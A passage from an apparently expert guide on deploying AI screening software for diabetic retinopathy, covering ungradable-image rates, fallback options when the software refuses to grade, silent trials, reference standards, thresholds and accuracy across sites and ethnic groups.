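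The 41.0% is not a rate of false referrals. Much of the disagreement in studies like this is between none and mild or between mild and moderate, where human graders also disagree. A change from none to mild would not trigger a referral in the United States. Some of the software's high grades may also have been right, because the reference standard was a single ophthalmologist's examination, which can miss lesions that a reading centre would find.

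That probably explains only part of it. When ophthalmologists graded the same pictures, the software's grade was higher than theirs in 43.6% of cases and lower in 0.9%. Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, which compared IDx-DR with two retina specialists in 1,141 patients at an eye hospital in Lausanne. The software graded 102 patients as having moderate or severe retinopathy. The specialists agreed that four had disease at that level, and they had checked most of the disputed cases by injecting a dye that makes the retinal vessels visible. The patients had no retinopathy when they joined the programme, so a low share of true positives was to be expected, but four in 102 is very low. The study had only four moderate cases and no severe ones for the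 software to miss, so it is weak evidence for Riotto and colleagues' conclusion that doctors can fully trust a negative result.

The system under-graded 26 patients at Karlsburg. For 23 of them, an ophthalmologist who looked at the photographs also gave a milder grade than the one from the examination. The missing signs probably lay outside the area that two pictures per eye cover, where better software could not have found them.

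#### How much the protocol explains

The protocol probably accounts for most of the gap between Karlsburg's 63% and the pivotal trial's 96%, since the first attempt alone yielded about 62% in the trial. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis*, by Tran and colleagues, covers 1,052 consecutive patients in a primary care programme in the United States. Patients got drops only if their first pictures were ungradable, and 580 (55%) had gradable pictures without drops. Figures from these three groups of patients suggest that, with one attempt and no drops, IDx-DR will give a result for about 55% to 65% of people.

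The choice of patients matters too. Karlsburg's inpatients were younger than many screening populations, which should have helped, but the study also included children and people with treated retinopathy, whom the US label excludes. The roughly 100 patients with past laser treatment in the right eye accounted for more than a third of the cases in which operators got no pictures. The camera made a smaller difference. Operators used a Zeiss model for 47 patients and failed to get pictures from 40% of them, but for nearly all the others they used the Topcon model that the US label requires.

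Many images can be unusable even when a programme excludes difficult eyes. The Lausanne programme ran inside an eye hospital and sent people with known retinal disease, or with cloudy lenses or corneas, to ordinary consultations instead. The software still rejected the pictures of 209 of 1,350 patients, or 15.5%.

### The same job in different hands

Image quality may depend on who takes the photograph. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes a Temple University study led by medical student Madelyn Class, who presented it at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Research in Vision and Ophthalmology. At nine primary care sites, 42.5% of photographs were ungradable, compared with 14.5% at two ophthalmology clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the eye clinics had a trained ophthalmic photographer. Some of the primary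 care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains.

All the operators had been trained to use the camera. Class suggested that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested, and concluded that the university would have to keep monitoring each photographer. Patients were not randomly assigned to sites, so differences in age or eye disease could also have contributed. But more-than-mild retinopathy was more common at the eye clinics (24%, against 13% at the primary care sites), and at Karlsburg sicker eyes were harder to photograph. This makes it less likely that the primary care sites had patients who were harder to photograph.

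Beginners can get usable images from most eyes. Tran and colleagues note that most operators at the primary care sites in EyeArt's pivotal trial had never photographed an eye. They got gradable images from 90% of eyes at the first attempt and 97% with dilating drops where needed, compared with 98% at the eye-care sites.

The clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario, came close to the trial results. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes a cost study by Di Matteo, Whitestone and Bhambhwani in *BMJ Open Ophthalmology*, in which 189 of 202 patients (93.6%) completed an EyeArt screening. Their mean age was 70.8, much higher than in Karlsburg, and only three needed drops, so a programme can work with older patients. But this was one clinic with one type of camera, and the study did not test whether the screening results were correct. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement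 in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports an even higher figure for EyeArt, with 99.8% of images gradable without drops when taken with a Topcon desktop camera in constant lighting.

The difference matters most to the eye clinic that receives the referrals. Thunder Bay referred 55 people, 13 of them because the screening had failed. If Karlsburg had referred everyone with a moderate or severe grade and everyone without a result, it would have sent 472 of its 875 patients to a specialist, about two in three of them (320) because they had no readable picture.

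### What to measure in the first weeks

A new programme should start by counting everyone who sits down at the camera, because leaving people out can make the failure rate look much lower. In the Liberian study, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, 11.7% of the 1,357 eligible participants had no gradable eye. The researchers had already excluded 232 others whose eye conditions prevented a good picture. Of all 1,589 people photographed, about 25% either had no gradable eye or were excluded because of such conditions.

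For each person, staff should record whether a result came at the first attempt, after retakes, after dilating drops or not at all. A clinic using IDx-DR that gets results for 60% of people at the first attempt is doing about as well as the pivotal trial did. If it still has results for only 60% after retakes and drops, something is wrong. Staff should list separately any patients the operator could not photograph, because the software may not have logged them.

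Someone should also look through the failed pictures to see what went wrong. If they show eyelids or curtains, staff need more training. If most of the morning's pictures have dark edges, the room may need a better blind. If the failures are mainly due to cataracts, neither will help much, and the clinic needs more appointments with an eye specialist. Failures are also worth tracking by age and known eye disease, since Karlsburg's failure rate was much higher among people with severe retinopathy than overall.

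Operators should get their own results within days, and again after any long break from the camera. Ten failures among 100 patients are compatible with a true failure rate of about 5% to 17%. A few weeks' data are therefore enough to distinguish a good programme from one like Temple's primary care sites, but not to rank two competent nurses.

Staff should time the whole visit during the busiest hour, from the patient sitting down to the result appearing, because that is when a slow connection does the most harm.

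A very low rate of rejected pictures also needs checking. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, software at an Indian community health centre accepted pictures of 99.5% of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of those eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts, and the software rejected only about 8% of the pictures that the graders could not read. It also found just 26.5% of cases of macular swelling. A clinic can check whether its software accepts unreadable pictures by having two experienced people score a sample of the accepted ones. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* scored pictures 1 if they were perfect, 2 if they had minor flaws and 3 if nobody could grade them. If the two scorers disagreed about whether a picture was gradable, it counted as ungradable.

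## What to do when the system refuses to answer

The maker of an autonomous screening system decides how readily it refuses to give a result. A strict setting leaves many patients without a result, while a lenient one gives results to patients whose photos barely show the retina. The better setting depends on what the clinic does after a refusal. A strict setting can work well where staff can dilate pupils or book a prompt specialist appointment, but it is dangerous where they send the patient home.

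### The quality check

LumineticsCore looks for disease only if a patient's pictures pass its quality check. Dow, Khan and colleagues report in *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* that the software rejects all four of a patient's pictures if any one fails. If each picture had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, only 66% of patients would get a result. Real failures cluster in the same patients, which makes the loss smaller, but a modest failure rate per picture can still become a large one per patient.

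Coverage is the share of patients who get a result. Raising the quality threshold lowers coverage, but it should lower the error rate among those who still get a result, because software makes more mistakes on poor pictures. RetCAD, the rival program at the German diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, scores each picture's quality from 0 to 100 and recommends referral below 25, but still gives a disease score. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that RetCAD's accuracy rose with the quality score. An ophthalmologist rated pictures of 260 eyes, and the ones rated uninterpretable had an average quality score of 32, which is above the cut-off, so the software was accepting pictures that a doctor could not read.

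A quality check cannot catch every doubtful result, because a sharp picture may show borderline disease. At Stanford, Dow and colleagues compared several human assessments of the same patients on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was 0.71 when the software matched the specialist's examination and 0.06 when it did not. The software had accepted the pictures in both groups. A system could also refuse to answer when the disease is hard to grade, but it would need a measure of diagnostic certainty, which a picture-quality score does not provide.

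### Counting everyone who came

Refusals can easily double the number of referrals. At Karlsburg, where operators used no drops and could not retake rejected pictures, IDx-DR gave a result for 555 of 875 patients and graded 152 of them (27%) as moderate or worse. An eye clinic that planned from that percentage would expect about 240 referrals from the whole group. But Hunfeld and colleagues also had 320 patients without a result, and referring them all brings the total to 472, or 54%. The calculation is:

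Referral rate = coverage × share flagged + (1 − coverage)

Here that is 0.634 × 0.274 + 0.366 = 0.54. With 90% coverage and the same share flagged, the rate would be 35%.

Accuracy needs a similar correction. Let Se and Sp be the sensitivity and specificity among people who get a result. Let *a* be the share of people with the disease who get a result, and *b* the share of people without the disease who do. If the clinic refers everyone else:

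System sensitivity = *a* · Se + (1 − *a*)

System specificity = *b* · Sp

If the clinic refers every patient without a result to a specialist, those who are ill count as detected, provided they attend, and those who are healthy count as false alarms. Software that refused every patient would then have a system sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so neither figure means much without the other. If the clinic sends these patients home instead, system sensitivity drops to *a* · Se and specificity rises to *b* · Sp + (1 − *b*). Here *a* and *b* are the shares of ill and healthy patients who get a result, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity among patients who get one.

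*Customizing AI‐based screening* covers 1,716 patients at the same hospital, some of whom were also in Hunfeld's study. An ophthalmologist examined all of them and found more-than-mild retinopathy in 313. IDx-DR gave a result for 183 of those 313 (*a* = 58.5%) and for 962 of the other 1,403 (*b* = 68.6%). Among patients with a result, sensitivity was 90.2% and specificity 83.0%. The formulas give a system sensitivity of 94.2% and a system specificity of 56.9%.

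| Policy at Karlsburg | Patients referred | Ill patients not referred | System sensitivity | System specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, sending refused patients home | 329 | 148 | 52.7% | 88.3% |
| IDx-DR, referring refused patients | 900 | 18 | 94.2% | 56.9% |
| RetCAD, maker's disease threshold | 369 | 80 | about 75% | 90.4% |
| RetCAD, lower disease threshold | 766 | about 15 | about 95% | 66.5% |

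*The RetCAD rows use its disease score for everyone with a picture and refer the 98 patients who had none.*

RetCAD gave 94% of patients a disease score, while IDx-DR gave 67% a result, but at the maker's threshold RetCAD missed 80 ill people, 13 of them with severe disease. When the researchers lowered the score needed for a referral, RetCAD caught about as many ill people as IDx-DR with 134 fewer referrals. They chose the new threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. RetCAD's maker also supplied the analyses free of charge. Even so, the comparison shows that a clinic can get high sensitivity without refusing a third of its patients, if it accepts more false alarms among those who get a result.

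### Choosing a fallback

A retake is the easiest fallback because the patient is still at the camera. It works well when an eyelid blocks the image or the focus is poor, but badly when the pupil is small. At the Stanford clinics, assistants could make up to four attempts without dilating drops, and 446 of 1,222 visits (36.5%) still ended without a result. Further training raised the share of visits with a result to just over 70% in the second year.

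#### Dilating and repeating

The best evidence on drops in routine care comes from *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis*, a Mayo Clinic study of 1,052 primary care patients. Seminara reports in *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* that IDx-DR could not grade 472 of these patients without drops, that 440 of the 472 had drops and a second set of pictures, and that the share of patients graded then rose from 55% to 91.7%, or 965 patients. IDx-DR therefore graded 385 of the 440 after drops, about seven in eight.

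Dilating 440 people's pupils prevented an estimated 330 specialist visits. The software flagged 138 of the 965 people it could grade (14.3%), and adding the 87 who never got a result gives 225 referrals. Without drops, referring all 472 failures and 14.3% of the other 580 people would have meant about 555 referrals.

Human readers also looked at every picture. They confirmed more-than-mild retinopathy in 38 of the 138 flagged patients (27.5%) and found no cases that the software had missed. With only 38 cases, however, the software's true sensitivity could be about 91% rather than the observed 100%. The readers were also judging photographs, so disease outside the frame would not have counted as a miss. Human review had a clearer benefit in reducing false alarms, because reading the flagged patients' pictures could have spared 100 of them an unnecessary referral.

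A clinic willing to use dilating drops can save time by predicting who will need them. At Johns Hopkins, in the period before staff began dilating patients' pupils after a failed attempt, 123 of 241 patients (51%) got no result. *Risk Factors for Nondiagnostic Imaging in a Real-World Deployment of Artificial Intelligence* (Shou, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) found that the odds of failure roughly doubled with every ten years of age and were nearly three times as high for smokers as for non-smokers. The odds were nearly six times as high for people with type 1 diabetes, although that estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.5 to 23).

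Shou and colleagues propose giving drops before the first picture to patients whose pictures are likely to fail. Their model's inputs include race, sex and high blood pressure. If one patient's pictures failed and another's passed, the model would rate the first patient as higher risk about 76% of the time. That is good enough to organise a morning's queue, though some patients would get drops they did not need.

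Age alone may be a workable guide to who needs drops. At the Mayo Clinic, 69% of patients aged 70 or older had no gradable picture without them, compared with 38% of younger patients. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes a trial that used no drops, because pilot studies had found them unnecessary in young people.

#### Asking a person to read the pictures

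Human readers can often grade what the software rejects. At Stanford, a single retina specialist could interpret 88.1% of the refused visits, and three specialists judged 77.7% readable by consensus. Adding the specialist raised the share of visits with a result from 63.5% to about 96%, or about 92% using the stricter consensus. Only 36 eyes that neither the software nor the specialist could read were later examined in the study. Three of them had more-than-mild retinopathy, and one could not be assessed because of a dense cataract.

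At Karlsburg, by contrast, ophthalmologists could read only about 40 of the 228 rejected sets. Stanford's assistants had more attempts at each picture, and its patients came from primary care and endocrinology clinics, not hospital wards. Its readers could also adjust brightness and contrast. A clinic should therefore have someone read about 50 of its own rejected sets before it pays for a reading service.

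Human readers also disagree about which images are good enough to grade. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that readers in one urban programme called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, IDx-DR refused to grade 81 patients whom at least one of three ophthalmologists did grade, but none of the 81 was graded by all three. So software that refuses more often than a single doctor is not necessarily too cautious.

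Having people read the photographs that the software refuses to grade can also miss disease that a referral would have caught. In a smaller Stanford comparison with in-person examinations, the specialists' consensus on photographs had a sensitivity of 69.5%, although the confidence interval ran from 51% to 88%. Suppose the software gives a result for 60% of ill patients and detects disease in 90% of them. If the clinic refers the other 40%, overall sensitivity is 94%. If readers grade their photographs instead and catch 70% of the disease, it falls to 82%. The clinic avoids many appointments, but some ill people whom it would have referred now get a negative result.

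#### Referring directly

Direct referral finds the most disease if patients attend, but it uses the most specialist time. It is the right choice when the cause of the refusal will not go away. Scotland's screening programme examines people with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, when photography fails. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first pictures were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy and 10.0% had some, but 28.4% still had ungradable pictures, so waiting for the next routine photograph would have left them without a result a second time.

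A sensible order for most clinics is to retake the picture once or twice, then dilate the pupils with drops, then refer the patient to a specialist. A clinic can add a human reader between drops and referral if the answer comes within days and the reader refers anyone whose pictures remain doubtful. Someone with a known dense cataract, or whose pictures failed last year even with drops, can go straight to a specialist.

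### When the software answers anyway

A low refusal rate can be misleading. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, researchers in northern India compared three companies' software on 250 people and chose the best overall performer. It gave an answer for all 500 eyes, including 16 that the reference grader could not read. Its specificity was 96%, but its sensitivity was only 68%.

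The company then spent four months adapting the software, partly by training it to grade macular swelling. At a community health centre in Punjab, the adapted software gave an answer for 46 of the 50 eyes that human graders could not read, including all 21 with cataracts. If it had refused, the patients with cataracts would have been sent to someone who could also have dealt with the cataracts.

The software found about 79% of referable disease overall, but it found macular swelling in only nine of the 34 eyes where the graders saw it. The graders could record swelling only in photographs they could read, so a stricter quality check would not have solved the problem in the 25 eyes the software missed. The graders had no scans and relied on fatty deposits visible in the photographs, so the true number of swollen maculas is unknown.

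The study also reports a sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy, which cannot be right. The software detected retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders in 189, so the software found at most 66% of them. The published sensitivity and specificity (64.7%) appear to be swapped, as do the two predictive values, and all four figures roughly fit the counts once each pair is switched back. The abstract repeats the 99.6%, so a health department relying on it would think the software missed almost no eyes with retinopathy, when it missed about a third.

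Software can also refuse to grade many eyes and still miss a large share of the unreadable ones. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a program on 11,199 people whose eyes field workers had photographed at home with handheld cameras. The program recognised 65% of the eyes that human graders could not read and graded the other 35%. It also refused about 9% of the eyes they could read. When each refusal was counted as a referral, the program referred 72% of the eyes that needed a hospital visit because of disease or an unreadable picture. The graders had more pictures of each eye than the software, which explains part of the disagreement. But a clinic that compared only the total number of refusals would not notice that the software and the graders often refused different eyes.

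### Who gets no result

Patients who get no result tend to have worse eyes than those who do. In the larger Karlsburg study, 23% of patients without an IDx-DR result had more-than-mild retinopathy, compared with 16% of those with one. Hunfeld and colleagues found that the software also failed more often when patients had poor sight, rejecting the pictures of 36% of those in the quarter with the worst left-eye vision.

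Ungradable images are not always linked with serious retinopathy. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covered 799 patients in a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives who had ungradable images and then a dilated examination within a year. About 3% had severe or proliferative retinopathy and 2.9% had macular swelling, and the paper concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common than among other patients. It could not count people who never attended an examination, and 24% of those examined had a diagnosis of retinopathy with no recorded severity. The finding is reassuring about that programme, but it does not show that clinics elsewhere can safely send patients home when the system refuses to answer. These patients may also have other eye conditions that need treatment, such as cataract.

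Age explains much of the pattern, and social disadvantage may add to it. In *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, people with an ungradable photograph or scan in at least one eye were older, had more illnesses, lived in more deprived areas and were more often from non-White backgrounds. These people often have the most difficulty arranging another appointment.

The refused patient has to travel and give up time for that appointment, and the eye clinic has to find room for it. The maker may lose nothing, and its accuracy figures can improve if the software refuses the hardest pictures. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* found that most studies had left out images that human graders could not read. A buyer can discourage excessive refusals by writing into the contract a minimum coverage, measured on the clinic's own patients, and a limit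 on how many unreadable pictures the software may accept. *From validation to public health impact* recommends that programmes publish their ungradable rates by site, camera, age and deprivation, and state whether a refusal leads to a repeat picture, eye drops, a human reading or a referral.

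## Checking accuracy on local patients

A clinic can measure how well a system works on its own patients before anyone relies on the results. In a silent trial, the software analyses images from routine screening, but nobody acts on its disease results and patients get their usual care. Someone later compares the hidden results with a reference standard. For many medical AI products, buyers have little other evidence. In an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US, only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial (reported by HealthDay, 2026). The retinopathy systems have more evidence behind them, but their accuracy has still varied from place to place.

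### Setting up a silent trial

One of the largest local accuracy checks took place in England's diabetic eye screening programme. Heydon, Egan and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, ran the EyeArt algorithm on images from 30,405 consecutive screening visits at three centres. Human graders read the images as usual and decided what happened to each patient. The researchers moved copies on encrypted disks to a secure computer facility, where EyeArt processed them without access to the human grades. They included every image, even blurred or partial ones and photographs of cataracts.

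*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. It found no formal guidelines for these trials, and researchers ran and described them in widely different ways. mivision, an eye-care magazine, reports that a collaboration called Project CANAIRI is now writing guidance. The project's leader wants silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI.

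During a local trial, a clinic should hide the disease result but show the camera operator the message about picture quality. If the clinic hides all the software's output, nobody knows to retake a bad picture, and the trial measures only how often the first attempt works. In IDx-DR's pivotal trial, staff got feedback on the pictures but never saw a disease result.

The clinic also needs someone to read the pictures soon, because a silent trial may reveal disease that needs treatment. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026), an ophthalmologist at a hospital in Lodi, Italy, graded the pictures within 14 days of the visit without seeing the software's result.

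### Choosing the reference standard

The choice of reference standard can change a system's measured sensitivity by more than 20 percentage points. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx‐DR device* (van der Heijden, Abramoff and colleagues, 2018) compared the software with three retina specialists in the Netherlands. The specialists graded the same patients on two scales, one from the European diabetes study EURODIAB and one that eye doctors use internationally (the ICDR scale). *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) reports that IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% on the European scale and 68% on the international one. Specificity was similar on both, at 84% and 86%.

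The software's results were the same in both comparisons, but the two scales had different thresholds for referral. The predictive values van der Heijden and colleagues published imply that about 8% of patients needed referral on the international scale and fewer than 5% on the European one. The software cleared about a third of the patients who needed referral on the international scale. The 91% sensitivity on the European scale is a rough estimate, because only 22 people had referable disease by that measure. The software detected 20 of them, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

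A clinic should therefore use the grade at which its own eye specialists want a referral. If they want to see everyone with moderate disease on the international scale, the relevant Dutch figure is 68%.

Results are often better for severe disease than for milder disease, so a buyer should ask which level a quoted figure describes. In a second Dutch study, IDx-DR detected 79.4% of more-than-mild retinopathy and 100% of vision-threatening retinopathy, according to Medical Xpress (2019). The maker funded that study, and all but one of its authors had financial ties to the company. In the US pivotal trial, Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.6% for people who needed an immediate specialist examination, about ten points above the headline figure. In the first Dutch study, however, sensitivity was lower for vision-threatening disease, at only 62% to 64%.

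#### Who decides the grade

A single specialist is the cheapest reference standard but can miss disease. *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* tested software on Indigenous Australians and used a three-person panel to decide the true grade. The software found 98.0% of more-than-mild retinopathy, while a retina specialist found 87.1%. If the researchers had used that specialist's grades as the reference standard, they would have counted much of the extra disease the software found as false alarms.

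Specialists also disagree with one another. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, six ophthalmologists in Poland and India graded pictures from 758 patients, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. IDx-DR found 141 of the 142 people who had referable disease according to the ophthalmologists' consensus, but it also flagged 191 of the 616 without it. The researchers had already removed 107 patients with poor pictures, so these figures describe only people who were easier to photograph.

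Two readers who cannot see the software's result, with a third to settle disagreements, are a reasonable standard for most clinics. They will still miss disease outside the photograph and some swelling of the macula. A clinic that can afford it should also give some patients, including people the software cleared, a dilated examination and a macular scan.

The clinic also needs to know how good its current graders are. Human graders in the first Dutch study had sensitivities of 63% to 92%, according to the Dutch clinical guideline *Diabetische retinopathie* (Richtlijnendatabase, 2023). Software that finds 85% of cases could therefore be better or worse than the clinic's current graders.

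### Choosing the threshold

Most of these programs calculate a score for each patient and flag anyone above a set threshold. A lower threshold finds more disease and raises more false alarms. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of an early test of Google's software on 4,997 US patients at two thresholds. Sensitivity was 90.3% and specificity was 98.1% at the higher threshold, compared with 97.5% and 93.4% at the lower one.

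Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and 100 of them have referable disease. Switching to the lower threshold finds about seven more of them and adds 42 false alarms, or six for each extra case. If only 50 have the disease, the switch finds between three and four more cases and adds 45 false alarms, or about 12 for each. The lower threshold is therefore easier to justify where the disease is common, or where a human can check flagged pictures before anyone travels.

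Many buyers cannot choose the software's threshold. The software at the Lodi hospital reports only "suspected" or "not suspected", and Vassallo and colleagues could not change the maker's threshold or see the underlying score. Other products have more than one setting authorised by the regulator. Clinics using these products should choose only from those settings, using one group of patients to pick the setting and another to test it.

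### What the disease rate does to false alarms

A flagged result means less where fewer people have the disease, and a formula shows by how much. It uses sensitivity (Se), specificity (Sp) and the share of patients with the disease (*p*):

Positive predictive value = Se × *p* / [Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)]

IDx-DR's headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% give these results for 1,000 people with readable pictures:

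| | 23.8% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 238 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly | 208 | 44 |
| Missed | 30 | 6 |
| False alarms | 71 | 88 |
| Positive predictive value | about 75% | 33% |

Three out of four referred patients need the appointment in the first clinic, but only one out of three does in the second, although the software is just as accurate there.

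The second column is closer to ordinary screening. According to Richtlijnendatabase, the 23.8% came from enrichment in the pivotal trial, while in the English programme 7.2% of visits were referable, including 2.4% with ungradable pictures. The other 4.8% had referable disease that graders could see.

At Lodi the rate of referable disease was lower still, at 2.4% (25 of 1,051 patients), because patients who already had a retinopathy diagnosis were not screened. The software flagged all 25, along with 246 others, for a positive predictive value of 9.2%. A third of those 246 had mild retinopathy. Neither the software nor the ophthalmologist could label a picture ungradable, so every poor picture got a disease result, usually "suspected".

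### Where accuracy held up

#### After deployment in India

Google's ARDA software has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The study by Brant and colleagues is valuable because it checked the software in routine use, years after launch. About once a quarter between January 2019 and July 2023, they drew a random sample of pictures from 45 sites, about 1% of the total. Three US ophthalmologists graded each picture. The final sample had 4,537 patients, with one picture each.

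On readable pictures, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded a few of the 146 severe cases too mildly, but those grades still called for referral, so it referred all 146 to a specialist. For a wider group that included macular swelling, sensitivity was 95.9%, and 3.7% of the patients would have gone without a referral.

ARDA could not grade 20.9% of the pictures, while the ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%. The accuracy figures exclude ungradable pictures, but the programme refers those patients, so no one with severe disease went unexamined because ARDA could not grade their picture. These referrals did add work, since ARDA could not grade about one in three pictures from patients over 60. ARDA also graded 257 pictures as severe or proliferative, compared with the ophthalmologists' 146. This over-grading was milder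 than at Karlsburg.

The study has some weaknesses. It included only pictures on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. The graders used fatty deposits in flat photographs to judge macular swelling, without a scan. The study found no missed cases among 146, but the true miss rate could still be about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that ARDA has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease, and at that scale a 2% miss rate would mean more than 400 people missed. Google staff helped write the paper, but few companies have published any comparable check.

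#### Against specialists in Thailand

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ARDA on 7,651 patients at primary care sites in Thailand, with its results in use. Regional retina specialists over-read every image as a safety check. A separate group of retina specialists provided the reference standard against which both the software and the over-readers could be scored.

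| Vision-threatening retinopathy | ARDA | Specialist over-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |

The software found more of the disease than the specialists and raised about as many false alarms. This is strong evidence for using it in that programme, because doctors like these specialists would otherwise have made the decision.

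The sites referred 31.5% of all patients to a specialist, including those with ungradable images and those with poor eyesight. The study excluded people already diagnosed with severe retinopathy or macular swelling, and anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph. Its accuracy figures therefore apply to patients with no earlier diagnosis of either condition whose eyes the clinic can photograph.

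*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care and endocrinology settings* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest result from a smaller Australian trial. The trial enrolled 863 people at five sites and found a sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 96.1%. The software could not grade 13.4% of the images, and human graders could not grade 15.6%. The sites referred patients whose images the software could not grade.

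### Where accuracy varied

#### EyeArt in the English programme

EyeArt found nearly all the serious disease in the English silent trial, but it flagged half of all visits. Heydon and colleagues counted a visit as flagged if the software could not assess the pictures, and as needing referral if human graders found it ungradable, which happened in 739 visits. With these rules, sensitivity was 95.7% and specificity was 54.0%.

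EyeArt wrongly cleared 95 visits, and the graders had been unable to read the pictures from 78 of them. Without the ungradable visits, sensitivity rises to 98.8%. EyeArt flagged all 462 visits with moderate-to-severe or proliferative retinopathy.

The low specificity is partly because this version of EyeArt flagged any retinopathy, while English graders refer only more serious disease. Nearly half of the 12,984 false alarms were patients with retinopathy at a level that England monitors without a referral. Some of them would be referable in the United States, where the referral threshold is lower. But EyeArt also flagged 32% of people with no retinopathy, ranging from 29% in Gloucestershire to 35% in south-east London.

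This performance could still be useful in England, where human graders would read only the flagged pictures, which would halve their work. A clinic with no graders would have to send half its patients to a specialist, and only about one in ten of those patients would have referable disease.

#### Eight systems in London

A later English study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), tested eight systems on the same patients. It processed 202,886 screening visits from north-east London in 2021 and 2022, and analysed the 201,438 with complete grades. Staff there routinely dilate patients' pupils. The reference standard was the programme's final human grade, which the companies could not access.

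The study counted every software refusal or technical failure as a flag. It reported sensitivity twice, once excluding visits that human graders found ungradable and once counting them as needing referral.

| System | Sensitivity, ungradable left out | Sensitivity, ungradable counted | Sensitivity for proliferative disease | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 99.5% | 69.5% |
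| EyeArt 3.0 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 39.8% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 97.5% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 95.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 98.7% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 97.1% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 97.7% | 24.6% |

*The false-positive rate is the share of visits without referable disease that the system flagged.*

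All eight systems found at least 95% of proliferative disease. Most of the variation came from people with mild retinopathy and signs of disease near the macula. These people are referred in England, but human graders also disagree about them.

Some of the differences between systems come from their thresholds. MONA flagged few people and missed more disease, while NEC flagged more than two-thirds of people who did not need referral. But thresholds cannot explain why EyeArt found more disease than Eyecheckup with far fewer false alarms, or why OphtAI did better than DRISTi on both measures. For proliferative disease, though, DRISTi did better than OphtAI.

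The second column of figures matters most to a clinic with many older patients. MONA's sensitivity falls by nine percentage points when ungradable visits are included, and the published percentages imply that it cleared nearly two-thirds of those visits. EyeArt flagged about 96% of them.

England expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only Remidio exceeded both, and only with the ungradable visits left out. Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the software to decide which pictures humans need to read. Low specificity is acceptable for that purpose, but an autonomous clinic that refers every flagged patient needs both high sensitivity and high specificity.

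#### Results by ethnicity and age

The London patients were 32% White, 17% Black and 39% south Asian. For moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, each system's sensitivity usually differed by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi detected 91.0% of referable cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, and Retmarker detected 87.6% and 80.3%.

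Both of these systems also raised more false alarms among White patients, so in effect they applied a lower threshold to that group. EyeArt had nearly equal sensitivity for White patients (97.8%) and Black patients (98.5%), but it flagged 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease, compared with 35.8% of such White patients. A fairness check based only on missed disease would not count those unnecessary referrals.

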